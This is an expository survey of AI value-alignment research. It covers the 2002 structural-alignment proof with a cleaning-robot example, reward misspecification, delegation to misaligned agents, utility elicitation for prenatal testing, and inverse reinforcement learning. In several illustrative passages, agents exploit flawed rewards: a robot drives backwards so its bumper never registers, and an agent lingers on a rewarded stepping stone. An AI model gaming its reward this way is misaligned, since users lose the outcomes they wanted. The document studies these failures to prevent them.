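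Shapiro and Gervasio planned to have the car learn passengers' preferences from corrections they gave as it drove, such as "Slow down!" Shapiro's dissertation had already taken a different approach, proving that a designer can always construct a reward under which the agent chooses what its user would prefer.

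## User-agent value alignment, 2002: the conditions and the proof

Shapiro developed the proof further with Ross Shachter, a decision analyst who worked on influence diagrams. In *User-agent value alignment* (2002), they considered a person who delegates to a program that has different values from hers and describes the world in different terms. They identified conditions that must hold before she can trust it, and proved that a designer can always create them.

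The paper appeared at AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* symposium, whose ten listed papers covered subjects such as safe control by reinforcement learning, adaptation in cars, and how primates learn safely. Much of the programme was about whether an agent stays reliable while it learns. In one experiment, for example, a planner that learned rules for guiding its search became much worse at solving problems. Shapiro and Shachter were instead concerned that an agent can learn well and still do harm, because it has learned to pursue something its user does not want.

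### Two descriptions of the same room

Paying an employee for results assumes that the employer and employee can both recognise those results. Shapiro and Shachter dropped that assumption. Their principal and agent have no "common problem frame", typically because the principal is a person and the agent is a machine that can sense and do only a few things. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot cares whether the room is clean and her vase is intact, but the robot has only a dirt sensor and a bumper switch. It cannot tell whether the vase is intact, so rewarding it for keeping the vase intact is useless.

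This difficulty also affects programs that try to learn a person's rewards. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, points out that someone judging a machine may use different rules from the machine's to keep track of the situation. The program then has to infer which situations she is judging, as well as how good she thinks they are.

Schoppers and Shapiro had left the user's measure with the designer. Shapiro and Shachter wanted to translate it into a reward that the agent could compute from its own features. Shapiro and Gervasio summarise the approach with two definitions:

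- *Structural alignment* holds when the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that its own reward also depends on.
- *Functional alignment* holds when the agent always chooses the action the user prefers.

Structural alignment concerns which features the reward uses, and a designer can check it without knowing how much the user values anything. Once the reward is structurally aligned, choosing the right numbers for it produces functional alignment.

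The agent does not have to sense everything the user cares about. The user may be happier when the sun is shining, but the robot cannot change the weather, so it needs no light sensor. If the robot can affect something the user cares about but cannot perceive it, it needs a *surrogate feature*. For the vase, this might be the bumper switch.

### The proof

The central result follows from these definitions in a few steps. The derivation below is a reconstruction, and the cleaning robot example is not Shapiro and Shachter's.

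Let *x* stand for the features that the agent's reward depends on, *a* for its action and *U* for the user's utility. Structural alignment means that for every *x* and *a*,

E[*U* | *x*, *a*] = E[*U* | *x*].

The left side is the user's expected utility given the agent's features and its action, and the right side is her expected utility given the features alone. If the two sides are equal, someone who knows *x* learns nothing more about how well things went for the user by finding out what the agent did.

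The designer now sets the reward for each *x* to the user's expected utility in that case, *R*(*x*) = E[*U* | *x*]. The expected reward of an action is

E[*R* | *a*] = Σ *P*(*x* | *a*) *R*(*x*)
= Σ *P*(*x* | *a*) E[*U* | *x*]
= Σ *P*(*x* | *a*) E[*U* | *x*, *a*]
= E[*U* | *a*].

The first line averages the reward over everything the action might lead to. The second substitutes the designer's choice of reward, and the third uses structural alignment. The last applies the standard rule that averaging the expected utility in each case gives the overall expected utility. Each action's expected reward for the agent therefore equals its expected utility for the user, so the agent and the user rank the actions in the same order.

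Without structural alignment, a reward based on *x* may still lead the agent to the right action by luck, but no such reward will do so in all circumstances. Suppose two actions are certain to produce the same *x*, but the user is better off with one of them. The agent receives the same reward either way, whatever number the designer has chosen, so it has no reason to take the better action.

### A robot and a vase

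Suppose the user assigns a utility of 10 to a clean room and −30 to a broken vase, and adds the two if both happen. A dirty room with the vase intact is worth 0. An analyst could find these numbers with a standard gamble. The user would be indifferent between leaving the room alone and a job with a 3/4 chance of a clean room and an intact vase and a 1/4 chance of a dirty room and a broken vase.

The robot can work fast or carefully, and half of all bumps break the vase:

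| | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cleaning the room | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a bump | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| User's expected utility | 3 | 7.7 |
| Expected reward for cleanliness alone | 9 | 8 |
| Expected reward with −15 per bump | 3 | 7.7 |

For fast work, the user's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 30 = 3. If the designer rewards cleanliness alone, the robot works fast, because its expected reward is 9 for fast work and 8 for the alternative. Structural alignment fails here because the robot's speed affects the vase, but the reward depends on neither the vase nor a surrogate for it.

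The designer therefore makes the reward depend on the bumper switch as well. A bump lowers the user's utility by 0.5 × 30 = 15 on average, so the reward for a bump is −15. The expected rewards now equal the user's expected utilities, and the robot works carefully.

The penalty does not have to be accurate for this decision, because anything above about 2.6 makes the robot careful. A designer who thought that only one bump in ten broke the vase, and set the penalty at 3, would still get the right behaviour. The exact figure matters when the choice is closer.

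### When a bump stops meaning the same thing

The bumper switch works as a surrogate because a bump is equally dangerous at either speed. Suppose instead that a careful bump breaks the vase 5% of the time, while a fast bump still breaks it half the time. The designer has watched the robot only in its careful mode and sets the penalty at 0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

With that penalty, fast work has an expected reward of 9 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 8.4 and careful work 8 − 0.02 × 1.5 = 7.97. The robot therefore works fast, which gives the user an expected utility of 3, whereas careful work would have given 7.97. The designer's estimate of the danger was correct for careful work, but the robot no longer worked carefully.

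Structural alignment has failed because the speed of a bump now gives information about the vase that the bump alone does not. The correct penalty is 15 at one speed and 1.5 at the other. Including speed in *x* and using both penalties fixes this, and it is easy to do because the robot can always read its own speed setting.

The problem is worse if the bumper covers only the front. A robot that cleans fast in reverse might hit things just as often, but the switch never closes. Its expected reward is 9, more than the 7.7 for careful work in the original example, so it learns to drive backwards. Raising the penalty for bumps doesn't help, because the robot never registers one. The designer has to add the direction of travel to *x* or put a bumper on the back.

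Both failures appear only once the robot behaves differently than it did when the designer chose the surrogate. The office robot's loud motor was the same kind of failure, because driving faster changed what being on schedule was worth to the user. A check of structural alignment should therefore cover everything the agent could do, including things it has never done, which is hard for a designer working from experience.

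### Why alignment is always possible and often expensive

Shapiro and Gervasio note that a designer who can't find a good surrogate can, as a last resort, let *x* be the agent's full set of actions and observations. Since *x* then includes the action, learning the action adds no information, so structural alignment holds automatically.

Even a robot with no bumper can be aligned this way. The designer estimates that broken vases reduce the user's utility by 6 on average when the robot works fast and by 0.3 when it works carefully, and deducts those amounts from the reward for cleaning. The robot's expected rewards are again 3 for fast work and 7.7 for careful work, although it cannot detect whether it has hit anything.

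The difficulty is the number of cases. If clean and bump are the only features, someone has to assess four combinations. A robot with ten on-off sensors and six actions can produce 1,024 × 6 = 6,144 combinations in one step, and about 38 million sequences over two steps. Someone has to estimate how well off the user is likely to be for each one. Shapiro and Gervasio admit that the assessment can become "quite large" without good surrogates, and were looking for ways to reduce it.

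The theorem is of little use when the surrogates amount to the full record of actions and observations. A designer who knows a user's expected utility for every possible record has already worked out which course of action is best for that user, and the reward only stores the answer. The theorem becomes useful when a few surrogates do nearly as well as the full record. Whether such surrogates exist depends on the job, and the proof doesn't show how to find them.

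### "Be all you can be"

Shapiro and Gervasio call the consequence of alignment the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and its designer knows this before the agent starts learning from its environment. They expected the guarantee to make people more willing to trust highly autonomous agents.

The guarantee can hold in advance because the proof works for any values of *P*(*x* | *a*), the chances that an action leads to each result. The designer has to know how bad a bump is for the user, but not how often the robot will bump into things, which it can learn in her house. If the furniture were so cramped that careful work caused a bump half the time, the expected reward for careful work would fall to 8 − 0.5 × 15 = 0.5. Supposing fast work was unaffected, the robot would switch to it, and the user would get 3 instead of the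 0.5 she would get from a robot programmed always to be careful.

How well an aligned agent performs still depends on what it can sense. Suppose half of all bumps break a vase because half the rooms contain one, and any bump in those rooms breaks it. A robot that cannot see vases works carefully everywhere, for an average of 7.7. A robot with a camera can work carefully in rooms with a vase, for 7.4, and fast in the others, for 9, which averages 8.2. Both are aligned, but the camera adds 0.5 per room. Shapiro and Shachter end their paper with distinctions that let the principal rank the expected quality of agents' behaviour. The two robots show why she would want to, since aligned agents can differ in how well they do their job.

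The designer also has to update the reward when adding the camera. If the penalty for a bump is still 15 in every room, the robot works carefully everywhere and the camera makes no difference. The penalty should be 30 in rooms with a vase and 0 in rooms without one. More generally, *x* has to include the effects of the action and anything relevant to the user's utility that the agent observes before acting.

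The guarantee covers only the action the user would prefer if she knew no more than the robot does. That can differ from the action she actually prefers. For example, if she can see that a room has no vase, she would tell the robot without a camera to hurry up.

By 2004 the proof had become the basis of a design methodology, presented at another AAAI symposium. Fear of what autonomous systems might do was holding back their use. The methodology treated this as a communication problem, in which the agent needs a better representation of the user's interests so that its choices don't have unintended effects, whereas most people attributed it to the agents' skills. Shapiro and Gervasio had already set out the two main steps. The designer gives the agent surrogates for some of what determines the user's utility, then sets the agent's reward in each situation it can perceive to the user's expected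 utility in the corresponding situation.

For the cleaning robot, this would mean running it at both speeds in a number of homes, recording what the owner finds after each bump, and asking her how many clean rooms would make up for a broken vase. This is practical for a small appliance, but Shapiro and Gervasio describe no case in which anyone assessed a real user and tested whether the aligned agent suited her.

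### What the proof takes for granted

The robot's owner could put a number on her vase, but if it had belonged to her grandmother, she might not be able to say how many clean rooms would make up for losing it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more generally that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, and argues that rational agents need not follow expected utility theory. If the owner has no stable rate of exchange between vases and clean rooms, E[*U* | *x*] is undefined and the proof does not apply. A decision analyst would reply that the robot still has to choose a speed, and that any speed implies some rate of exchange. That is a good reason to pick a number, but a weaker reason to think it represents the owner's values.

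Her preferences can also change after the assessment. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) observes that some research on value alignment treats values as static or singular. Icarus had this limitation, since all communication about values took place during the agent's design. Shapiro and Gervasio saw this as a shortcoming, so they planned to let passengers correct the car.

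The guarantee covers one user. If the vase belongs to the user's housemate and the user doesn't care about it, a reward for cleanliness alone is perfectly aligned with the user, and the robot will break one of the housemate's vases in every five fast runs. Hu (2026), in the Stanford lecture *Value Alignment*, says that accounts that consider only what the user intends, prefers or would benefit from leave out "people other than the user". If the robot is supposed to serve both housemates, functional alignment is impossible, because one prefers fast work and the other careful work. The designer then has to decide how to weigh their preferences. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats this as a question of governance, and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve that.

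The agent can learn how often it bumps into things, but it relies on its designer to specify how much a bump matters to its owner. If the owner moves her vases to a safer shelf, so that only one bump in a hundred breaks one, each bump lowers her utility by 0.3 on average. Fast work is then worth 8.88 to her, compared with 7.99 for careful work. The agent keeps working carefully because it still uses a penalty of 15 per bump. More experience won't correct this, because the agent observes bumps but not whether they break vases.

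Finally, the agent has to find the actions that its reward ranks highest. The structureless Icarus program failed to do so within 250,000 steps of simulated driving, and an aligned reward would not have helped it search. The guarantee also does not cover how the agent behaves while it is learning, which was a considerable gap for work presented at a symposium on safe learning agents. For example, a robot that has to try fast work 50 times to learn how bad it is will break about ten vases in the process.

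### Rewards over many steps

The proof above concerns a single choice, but an Icarus agent receives a reward at every step and tries to maximise the total. The designer therefore has to decide what the user's "expected utility" in a situation should cover. For example, the robot's owner may be pleased to see it waiting, fully charged, at the door of a dirty room, but only because it is about to clean. If the designer asks her how good this situation is and rewards the robot accordingly at every step, the robot may collect more reward by waiting at the door than by going in.

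*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a slight confusion of means with ends can do serious damage. In its example, an agent moves between three states. It spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone, where each step has a reward of −1, and then a goal with a large reward *M*, after which it returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay on the stepping stone.

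Suppose *M* is 20 and the agent needs 15 steps on average to leave the common state. A full circuit then takes 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.1 per step. Staying on the stepping stone earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. If the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of 2 because it leads to the goal, staying there earns the agent 2 per step, while completing circuits earns only 22/17, or about 1.3. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone permanently, and its user loses 1 at every step.

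Marklund and colleagues describe the faulty reward as a mixture of the true reward and the value function, which includes the rewards still to come. They prove that any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, produces the worst outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is slow enough to leave. With the numbers above, a 13% share is sufficient.

The theorem applies only to this three-state example. But Marklund and colleagues argue that other tasks should be vulnerable when the agent cannot return often to high-reward states but can return often to stepping stones that are worth little in themselves. They found this pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent learned its reward from human feedback. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to fetching a key, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

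Shapiro and Shachter's construction avoids the double-counting error if the designer rewards the agent in either of two ways. The designer can give one reward at the end, based on the whole record of what the agent did. The user then judges complete histories, so nothing is counted twice, but the number of histories is enormous. Alternatively, the designer can reward the agent at each step for what that step alone is worth to the user. This requires her utility to be a sum over steps, and the designer has to ask how good the present moment is if everything afterwards will be the same regardless.

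The instruction to set the reward equal to the user's expected utility for the corresponding situation doesn't include that qualification. A decision analyst would normally want the user to consider the consequences, because in a single decision the utility of an outcome should reflect everything that follows from it. The procedure therefore makes the error easy to commit, though not inevitable.

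Careful questions may not prevent this, since people habitually judge a situation by where it leads. In one of Marklund and colleagues' theorems, people compare single moves in this way, but the learning program treats their comparisons as judgements of immediate reward. The program then learns the value function instead of the reward, and more data does not help. Such judgements can be used harmlessly as potentials in the reward shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell. The robot would then earn a bonus for arriving at the door but gain nothing by standing there.

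### When imperfect alignment is good enough

Functional alignment requires the agent to always choose the action the user prefers. People often delegate on much weaker terms, such as to a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analysed when such delegation is rational, assuming that the principal and the agent both maximise expected utility.

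They first consider a principal who would rather hand over any decision than make it herself. If the agent shares her utility function, she has to trust its judgement completely, so whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she expects the same. If its utility function may differ from hers, a further theorem applies, provided that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values and the range of choices is rich enough. It shows that once the principal learns what the agent believes and values, she must share its preferences between actions. Someone who wants to delegate every decision therefore needs something close to what Shapiro and Shachter were trying to construct.

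Delegating a particular job requires much less. The cleaning robot rewarded only for cleanliness works fast and gives its owner an average utility of 3. That is much worse than the 7.7 she could get from an aligned robot, but better than the 0 she gets from a dirty room. If it is the only robot available and she won't clean the room herself, she should use it unless her vase is worth more than 45.

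Herrmann and colleagues weigh an agent's misalignment against its accuracy and its reach, meaning the options available to it. In their example of reach, Alice can choose whether to open any of three boxes with uncertain contents, and she gains about 0.67 on average if she decides sensibly. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two better boxes, which raises the average to 1.9. Alice would still gain by sending him even if he kept as much as 1.2 for himself each time.

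Their example of accuracy is less convincing. A box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Alice expects to lose $12.50 by opening it, so she leaves it shut. Bob is more averse to risk, but before deciding he learns one of the three amounts that are not in the box. His choices would bring Alice about $23 on average, so she should be willing to pay him up to that amount. Herrmann and colleagues set his fee at $50 and conclude that she should still delegate. That conclusion depends on a scoring method that counts an avoided loss as a gain, and the fee makes the losses that Bob avoids look larger. In expected money, a $50 fee leaves Alice about $27 worse off than if she had left the box shut. A misaligned agent with better information is still worth hiring at the right price.

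To do the calculation, Alice needs beliefs about Bob's values as well as his abilities. She also has to know her own utility function, which the 2002 proof takes as its starting point. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal who repeatedly faces the same sort of decision could learn from the results whether to delegate, though they accept that trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high.

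## Learning the user's utility function by asking and by watching

LookOut needs four utilities before it can decide whether to open a calendar, and an aligned reward needs the user's expected utility in every situation the agent can recognise. Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, observed that AI researchers had done a good deal of work on eliciting probabilities and relatively little on eliciting utilities. They thought this hard to justify, since utilities may differ from one problem to the next, while probabilities stay fairly stable. Over the next few years, some researchers wrote programs that tried to learn the user's utilities by asking as few questions as possible. Others wrote programs that inferred her utilities from the choices she made.

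### A six-hour interview

Much of the work on learning utilities by asking used one medical decision, whether a pregnant woman should be tested for Down's syndrome. She can have chorionic villus sampling (CVS), amniocentesis, or no test. Both tests can cause a miscarriage. CVS is riskier, but it is more accurate and doctors can do it earlier. A doctor can look up the probabilities, which depend mainly on her age, but her utilities are specific to her. According to *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000), clinics often used a single "universal" utility function instead, which led them to recommend testing to every woman over 35.

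Chajewska and her colleagues describe each outcome by the type of test, the health of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knows about the fetus, and whether she can have another pregnancy. These attributes have 3, 2, 3, 3 and 2 possible values, giving 108 outcomes. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, a conference paper from 2000, Chajewska and Koller (2013) reduce the list to 66 by removing very unlikely cases. They report that interviewers in this field got through about 10 outcomes an hour, so a full interview would take more than six hours. Practitioners also told them that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire.

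A weighted sum over the attributes would require far fewer questions, but it could lead an analyst to recommend the wrong test because the attributes interact. For example, the value of a future pregnancy depends on how the current one ends. A woman who has had a miscarriage will usually want to be able to conceive again, while a woman with a healthy baby may not.

An earlier method avoided the full interview by comparing each new patient with previous ones. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues 2013, first appeared in 1998) used a simplified problem with 22 outcomes and a database of 55 complete utility functions that Miriam Kuppermann had collected from patients. The model allowed 18 plans, such as "take CVS, and if the result is negative take no more tests", but only four were best for anyone in the database. To advise a new patient, the program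 had to find out which of the four suited her, and it could do this without learning most of her utilities.

The program grouped women for whom the same plan worked well and built a tree of yes-or-no questions to place a new patient in a group. In the two trees that Chajewska and colleagues print, the longest path has six questions for teenagers and five for women of 45. For teenagers, whose risk is very low, the first question is whether having an affected child without any testing would be extremely bad for them. For women of 45, the group depends on their attitudes to abortion and miscarriage.

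### What one answer is worth

By 2000, Chajewska, Koller and Parr had replaced the fixed tree with a program that calculates which question should improve its advice the most, then asks it. The program treats the patient's utility function as an uncertain quantity and starts with a probability distribution over it, learned from earlier patients.

An invented example shows how to put a value on a question. A patient has to decide whether to be tested, and the program believes she is one of two kinds of person:

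| | Probability | Utility of the test | Utility of no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly wants to know | 0.7 | 60 | 50 |
| Mainly fears a miscarriage | 0.3 | 20 | 50 |

If the program doesn't ask, it calculates an expected utility of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 for the test and 50 for no test. It recommends no test, even though the patient would probably prefer one, because wrongly recommending the test would lower her utility by 30, while wrongly recommending no test would lower it by only 10. If she tells the program which kind of person she is, it can recommend the better option in either case, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57. The question is therefore worth up to 7.

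The question is worth less if the patient sometimes answers wrongly. A wrong answer loses 10 for a patient who wants to know and 30 for one who fears a miscarriage, so a chance *e* of a wrong answer lowers the question's value by 0.7 × 10*e* + 0.3 × 30*e* = 16*e*. At an error rate of 10% the question is worth 5.4, and at about 44% it is worth nothing. The program should ask only if the value exceeds the burden on the patient of thinking about the question, which may be considerable when the subject is the loss of a pregnancy.

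This calculation averages the utilities of two possible people, so it depends on putting them on a common scale. Suppose we halve both utilities of the patient who fears a miscarriage, to 10 and 25. Her preferences don't change, because a utility function has no natural unit. But the test now has an expected utility of 45 and no test 42.5, so the program recommends the test, and the question is worth 4.5. The 1998 program fixed the scale by giving every woman a utility of 1 for a healthy baby after a healthy, fully informed pregnancy and 0 for her own death, presuming that death is equally bad for everyone. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, admits in a footnote that averaging over utility functions needs "calibration assumptions", and suggests that readers troubled by this think of the numbers as money. Neither answer is fully satisfying. A woman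 with small children may fear death more than one without, and giving death a utility of 0 for both hides that difference.

### Asking fewer than ten questions

The program of Chajewska and colleagues repeats the same steps for each patient:

1. It finds the plan with the highest expected utility, using the average of its current distribution for each outcome.
2. It estimates how much utility the patient would lose, on average, if it recommended that plan now and never learned her true utilities.
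3. If the expected loss is below a threshold, it stops and makes the recommendation.
4. Otherwise it asks the most valuable question, updates the distribution with her answer, and starts again.

Each question is a standard gamble with a fixed probability *p* of the best outcome. The program asks once and usually moves on to another outcome, whereas an analyst would vary *p* to find the user's point of indifference.

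The program can choose from infinitely many values of *p*, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable one always lies at a point where two plans tie. In the example, skipping the test has a utility of 50, so the program should ask whether the test is worth more or less than 50. Learning whether the test was worth more than 10 would not change its advice. The proof assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, or at least that their averages are linearly related. For more realistic distributions, the program uses an approximation.

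They tested the program on 51 utility functions from Kuppermann's study. They learned the distribution from four-fifths of the women, tested the program on the rest, and rotated the groups. The ranges below cover patients of different ages:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
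| Largest loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The program asked far fewer questions than an interview about every outcome would need, and far fewer than the 1998 method. It usually overestimated the loss, so it tended not to stop too early. The questions were also fairly easy to answer. People answer least reliably near their point of indifference, and the first question was on average 0.41 away from it on a scale from 0 to 1.

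The losses are more serious than they look. If the scale runs from the woman's own death to the best outcome, a loss of 0.01 is as bad for her as moving one percentage point of probability from the best outcome to death. The worst loss under the looser threshold, 0.28, would mean a terrible recommendation. A clinic would surely want the stricter threshold, and patients could still finish in a few minutes.

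The experiment also took each woman's answers from the utilities she had given in the earlier study, so the simulated patient never became tired, confused or upset. Chajewska and colleagues expect shorter interviews to improve decisions by reducing fatigue, which is plausible, but this experiment could not show it.

### Planning several questions ahead

The program looks only one question ahead, and Boutilier constructed a case in which that fails. A user values two neighbouring items in a ring of six at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05, but the program doesn't know which two she likes. For each neighbouring pair, there is a decision that yields one item or the other with equal probability. There is also a safe option worth about 0.75 to her.

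If the program learns that she likes item 6, the pair could be 5 and 6 or 6 and 1. The decision for 5 and 6 gives her a utility of 0.95 if that is the pair and 0.5 if it isn't, an average of 0.725, so the safe option is still better. If she doesn't like item 6, four pairs remain and the best gamble is even worse. No single answer changes the recommendation, so any question asked alone has a value of zero. But two or three answers are enough to identify the pair and raise her utility from 0.75 to 0.95. Boutilier assumes that each question lowers her utility by 0.02, so identifying the pair lowers it by about 0.05 on average, ignoring mistaken answers.

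Boutilier says the one-step method would ask nothing here and recommend the safe option. But under the stopping rule Chajewska and colleagues actually used, their program would not stop, because the expected loss is 0.2. It would just have no basis for choosing one question over another.

His remedy is to treat the whole interview as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a Markov decision process whose state the program cannot see. The hidden state is the user's utility function. At each step, the program can ask a question or make a final decision. A question carries a penalty and may get a mistaken answer, while a final decision ends the process and yields a reward equal to the user's expected utility. Under a good policy, the program considers what each answer would allow it to ask next.

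Such a problem can't be solved exactly, because there are infinitely many utility functions and infinitely many gambles to ask about. Boutilier instead computed an approximate solution in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, this took more than three hours, after which the program could choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. In his preliminary results, the program generally asked few questions, but it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was too loose.

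Both methods also need a believable starting distribution. Wang and Boutilier do without one in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*. They recommend the option whose worst possible loss is smallest, and choose questions to reduce that loss. In the testing example, the patient could lose 10 if the program recommends no test and 30 if it recommends the test, so it would first recommend no test, however common each kind of patient was. This is cautious, but it gives a very rare kind of patient as much influence as a common one.

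### Learning from what the user chooses

INCA, which Gervasio, Iba and Langley presented in 1999, helped users schedule responses to accidents with hazardous materials. Someone dealing with a chemical spill has no time to answer questions about gambles, so INCA learned from choices the user had to make anyway. It showed her several candidate schedules, she picked one to develop further, and INCA produced new candidates from it until she accepted one.

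INCA scored each schedule with a weighted sum of its attributes. When the user's choice disagreed with the scores, INCA adjusted the weights with a version of the *perceptron* algorithm, a simple method for learning from errors. In an invented example, the first attribute is the number of hazards the crews deal with in the first hour and the second is the number of crews held in reserve. INCA begins with weights of (1, 1). Schedule A has attributes (2, 1) and scores 3, while schedule B has (1, 3) and scores 4. INCA ranks B higher, but the user picks A.

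The algorithm adds the attributes of the chosen schedule to the weights and subtracts those of the rejected one:

(1, 1) + (2, 1) − (1, 3) = (2, −1).

A now scores 3 and B scores −1, so INCA ranks them as she does. But its weights now penalize reserves, though she never implied that reserves are bad. She may like reserves but care more about speed. If she next prefers a schedule of (2, 2) to one of (2, 1), the weights move to (2, 0) and the penalty disappears. The algorithm makes this correction only if it shows her schedules that allow such a comparison.

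Shapiro and Gervasio report, without giving figures, that INCA's profiles came to reflect the preferences of different users, and that in experiments it learned faster from more detailed guidance. Users could simply ask it to "improve schedule", or they could specify particular actions, start times and resources for one hazard. The faster learning makes sense, because a user who asks for a particular hazard to be dealt with sooner has told the program which attribute she cares about.

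The Adaptive Route Advisor, which Rogers, Fiechter and Langley presented in the same year, applied the idea to driving. It proposed routes that the driver could accept or change, and used her choices to infer the weights of a function for scoring routes. Suppose she takes a 30-minute route with two turns when a 25-minute route has eight. If time and turns are all that matter to her, avoiding six turns is worth at least five minutes, or 50 seconds a turn. Few drivers could have given that figure if asked. Because the advisor infers such trade-offs from the driver's choices, its designer doesn't have to guess them, as the designer of an Icarus car does.

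Errors in what these programs learn do little harm because a person makes every final choice. If the weights are wrong, INCA suggests a poor schedule and the user picks another, though only from those it shows her. The weights describe her preferences between definite schedules, but not necessarily her attitude to risk, which an agent would need to know to act for her when it was unsure of the results.

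### A passenger who corrects the driver

In 2003, Shapiro and Gervasio planned to combine INCA's learning method with an autonomous Icarus agent. The agent would drive a limousine for an opinionated passenger, who would say something like "Slow down!", "Change lanes to the right!" or "Go around that guy!" whenever he disagreed with it. The agent would obey if its skill allowed the action. It would then adjust its weights so that, in similar traffic, the requested action ranked above the one it had been taking. Because an Icarus skill is a hierarchy of routines, the passenger could ask the car to pass another vehicle without saying on which side.

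They made four predictions about how the system would behave:

- The passenger would correct the agent less and less often.
- The rate of corrections would level off at a point set by the best driving the skill allowed.
- It would reach that point after an acceptably small number of corrections.
- Giving the agent more measurements to base its estimates on would lower the final rate of corrections but slow the learning.

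They planned to measure the rate of corrections over a moving window of driving time and to survey passengers about their satisfaction. They also wanted to compare the system with one that learned from numerical ratings, and expected corrections to work faster because a correction tells the agent which action to take instead. The paper proposes this experiment as future work and has no results for any of the four predictions.

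The questionnaire would have been essential because a passenger who corrects a car less often may be satisfied with it, but he may also have given up on it or fallen asleep. The experts in the Lumiere studies similarly misread compliance.

The plan also changes what the agent's estimates mean. In the original Icarus, each estimate forecasts future reward. If a passenger's objection pushes the estimate for moving left below the one for slowing down, that estimate no longer forecasts reward and only ranks the action against others. The agent may suit the passenger better as a result. But the guarantee that an aligned agent will do its best for the user applies to an agent that maximises its reward. This agent would instead learn to do what its passenger says at each moment, even if he shouts "Slow down!" halfway through a safe overtaking manoeuvre.

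### Inverse reinforcement learning

A program can also learn from a person who is not using it. In reinforcement learning, an agent is given a reward and has to find good behaviour. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed this in 2000 and tried to infer the reward from the behaviour. They called the problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. It treats the person as an agent maximising a reward, so the reward the program recovers stands in for her utility.

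Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by describing every reward function for which an observed policy would be the best one. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive their condition from the standard theory of Markov decision processes. Let π be the observed policy and *V* its value function under some candidate reward that depends only on the state. The candidate fits if, for every state *s* and every alternative action *a*,

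Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, π(*s*)) *V*(*s*′) ≥ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′).

In words, the person's action must always lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action would lead to. The reward for the present state cancels out because she receives it whatever she does.

Suppose a woman can spend each evening in her sitting room or her kitchen, can move freely between them, and always chooses the sitting room. The condition then reduces to *R*(sitting room) ≥ *R*(kitchen). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this condition, as do 100 and 99, or 5 and −1,000. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, because both rooms are then equally good to her.

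This *degeneracy* is the central difficulty, and observing more of the same evenings doesn't reduce it. The reward-shaping theorem shows that the problem is worse still, because a bonus based on a potential never changes which policies are best. Someone who sees only the best behaviour therefore can't tell whether the reward includes such a bonus.

Ng and Russell's rule of thumb for choosing among the candidates was to prefer the reward that made the observed behaviour beat its alternatives by the widest margin, while keeping rewards small and simple. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the rule picks 1 for the sitting room and −1 for the kitchen. Two of their three algorithms assume that the whole policy is known, one storing the reward as a table and the other as a weighted sum of features. The third works from a sample of observed behaviour. They tested the algorithms on simple artificial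 problems in which the true reward was known. The results show that the algorithms can recover a reward from optimal behaviour, but they provide little evidence about people.

The choice among rewards matters once circumstances change. If the sitting-room heater breaks and lowers the reward of an evening there by 5, rewards of 1 and 0 imply that the woman will move to the kitchen, while rewards of 10 and 0 imply that she will stay. Both explain everything she did before, but a household robot relying on the wrong one would bring her dinner to the wrong room.

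Watching the woman in different conditions helps an observer infer her preferences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. But they also show that, in a model where people vary their actions somewhat, an observer can recover the reward by seeing the person pursue it in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. If the woman stayed in the cold sitting room at a cost of 5 and left it at a cost of 12, an observer would know roughly how much she preferred it.

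An agent that only has to do the same job as the person may not need to know the person's true reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so a policy that produces the same total of each feature as the expert's policy earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. The agent uses this to find a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, and the paper proves that it does so in a small number of iterations. The method works well for copying a skilled driver on the same roads, but it gives the agent no way to tell which of the driver's habits to keep on different roads.

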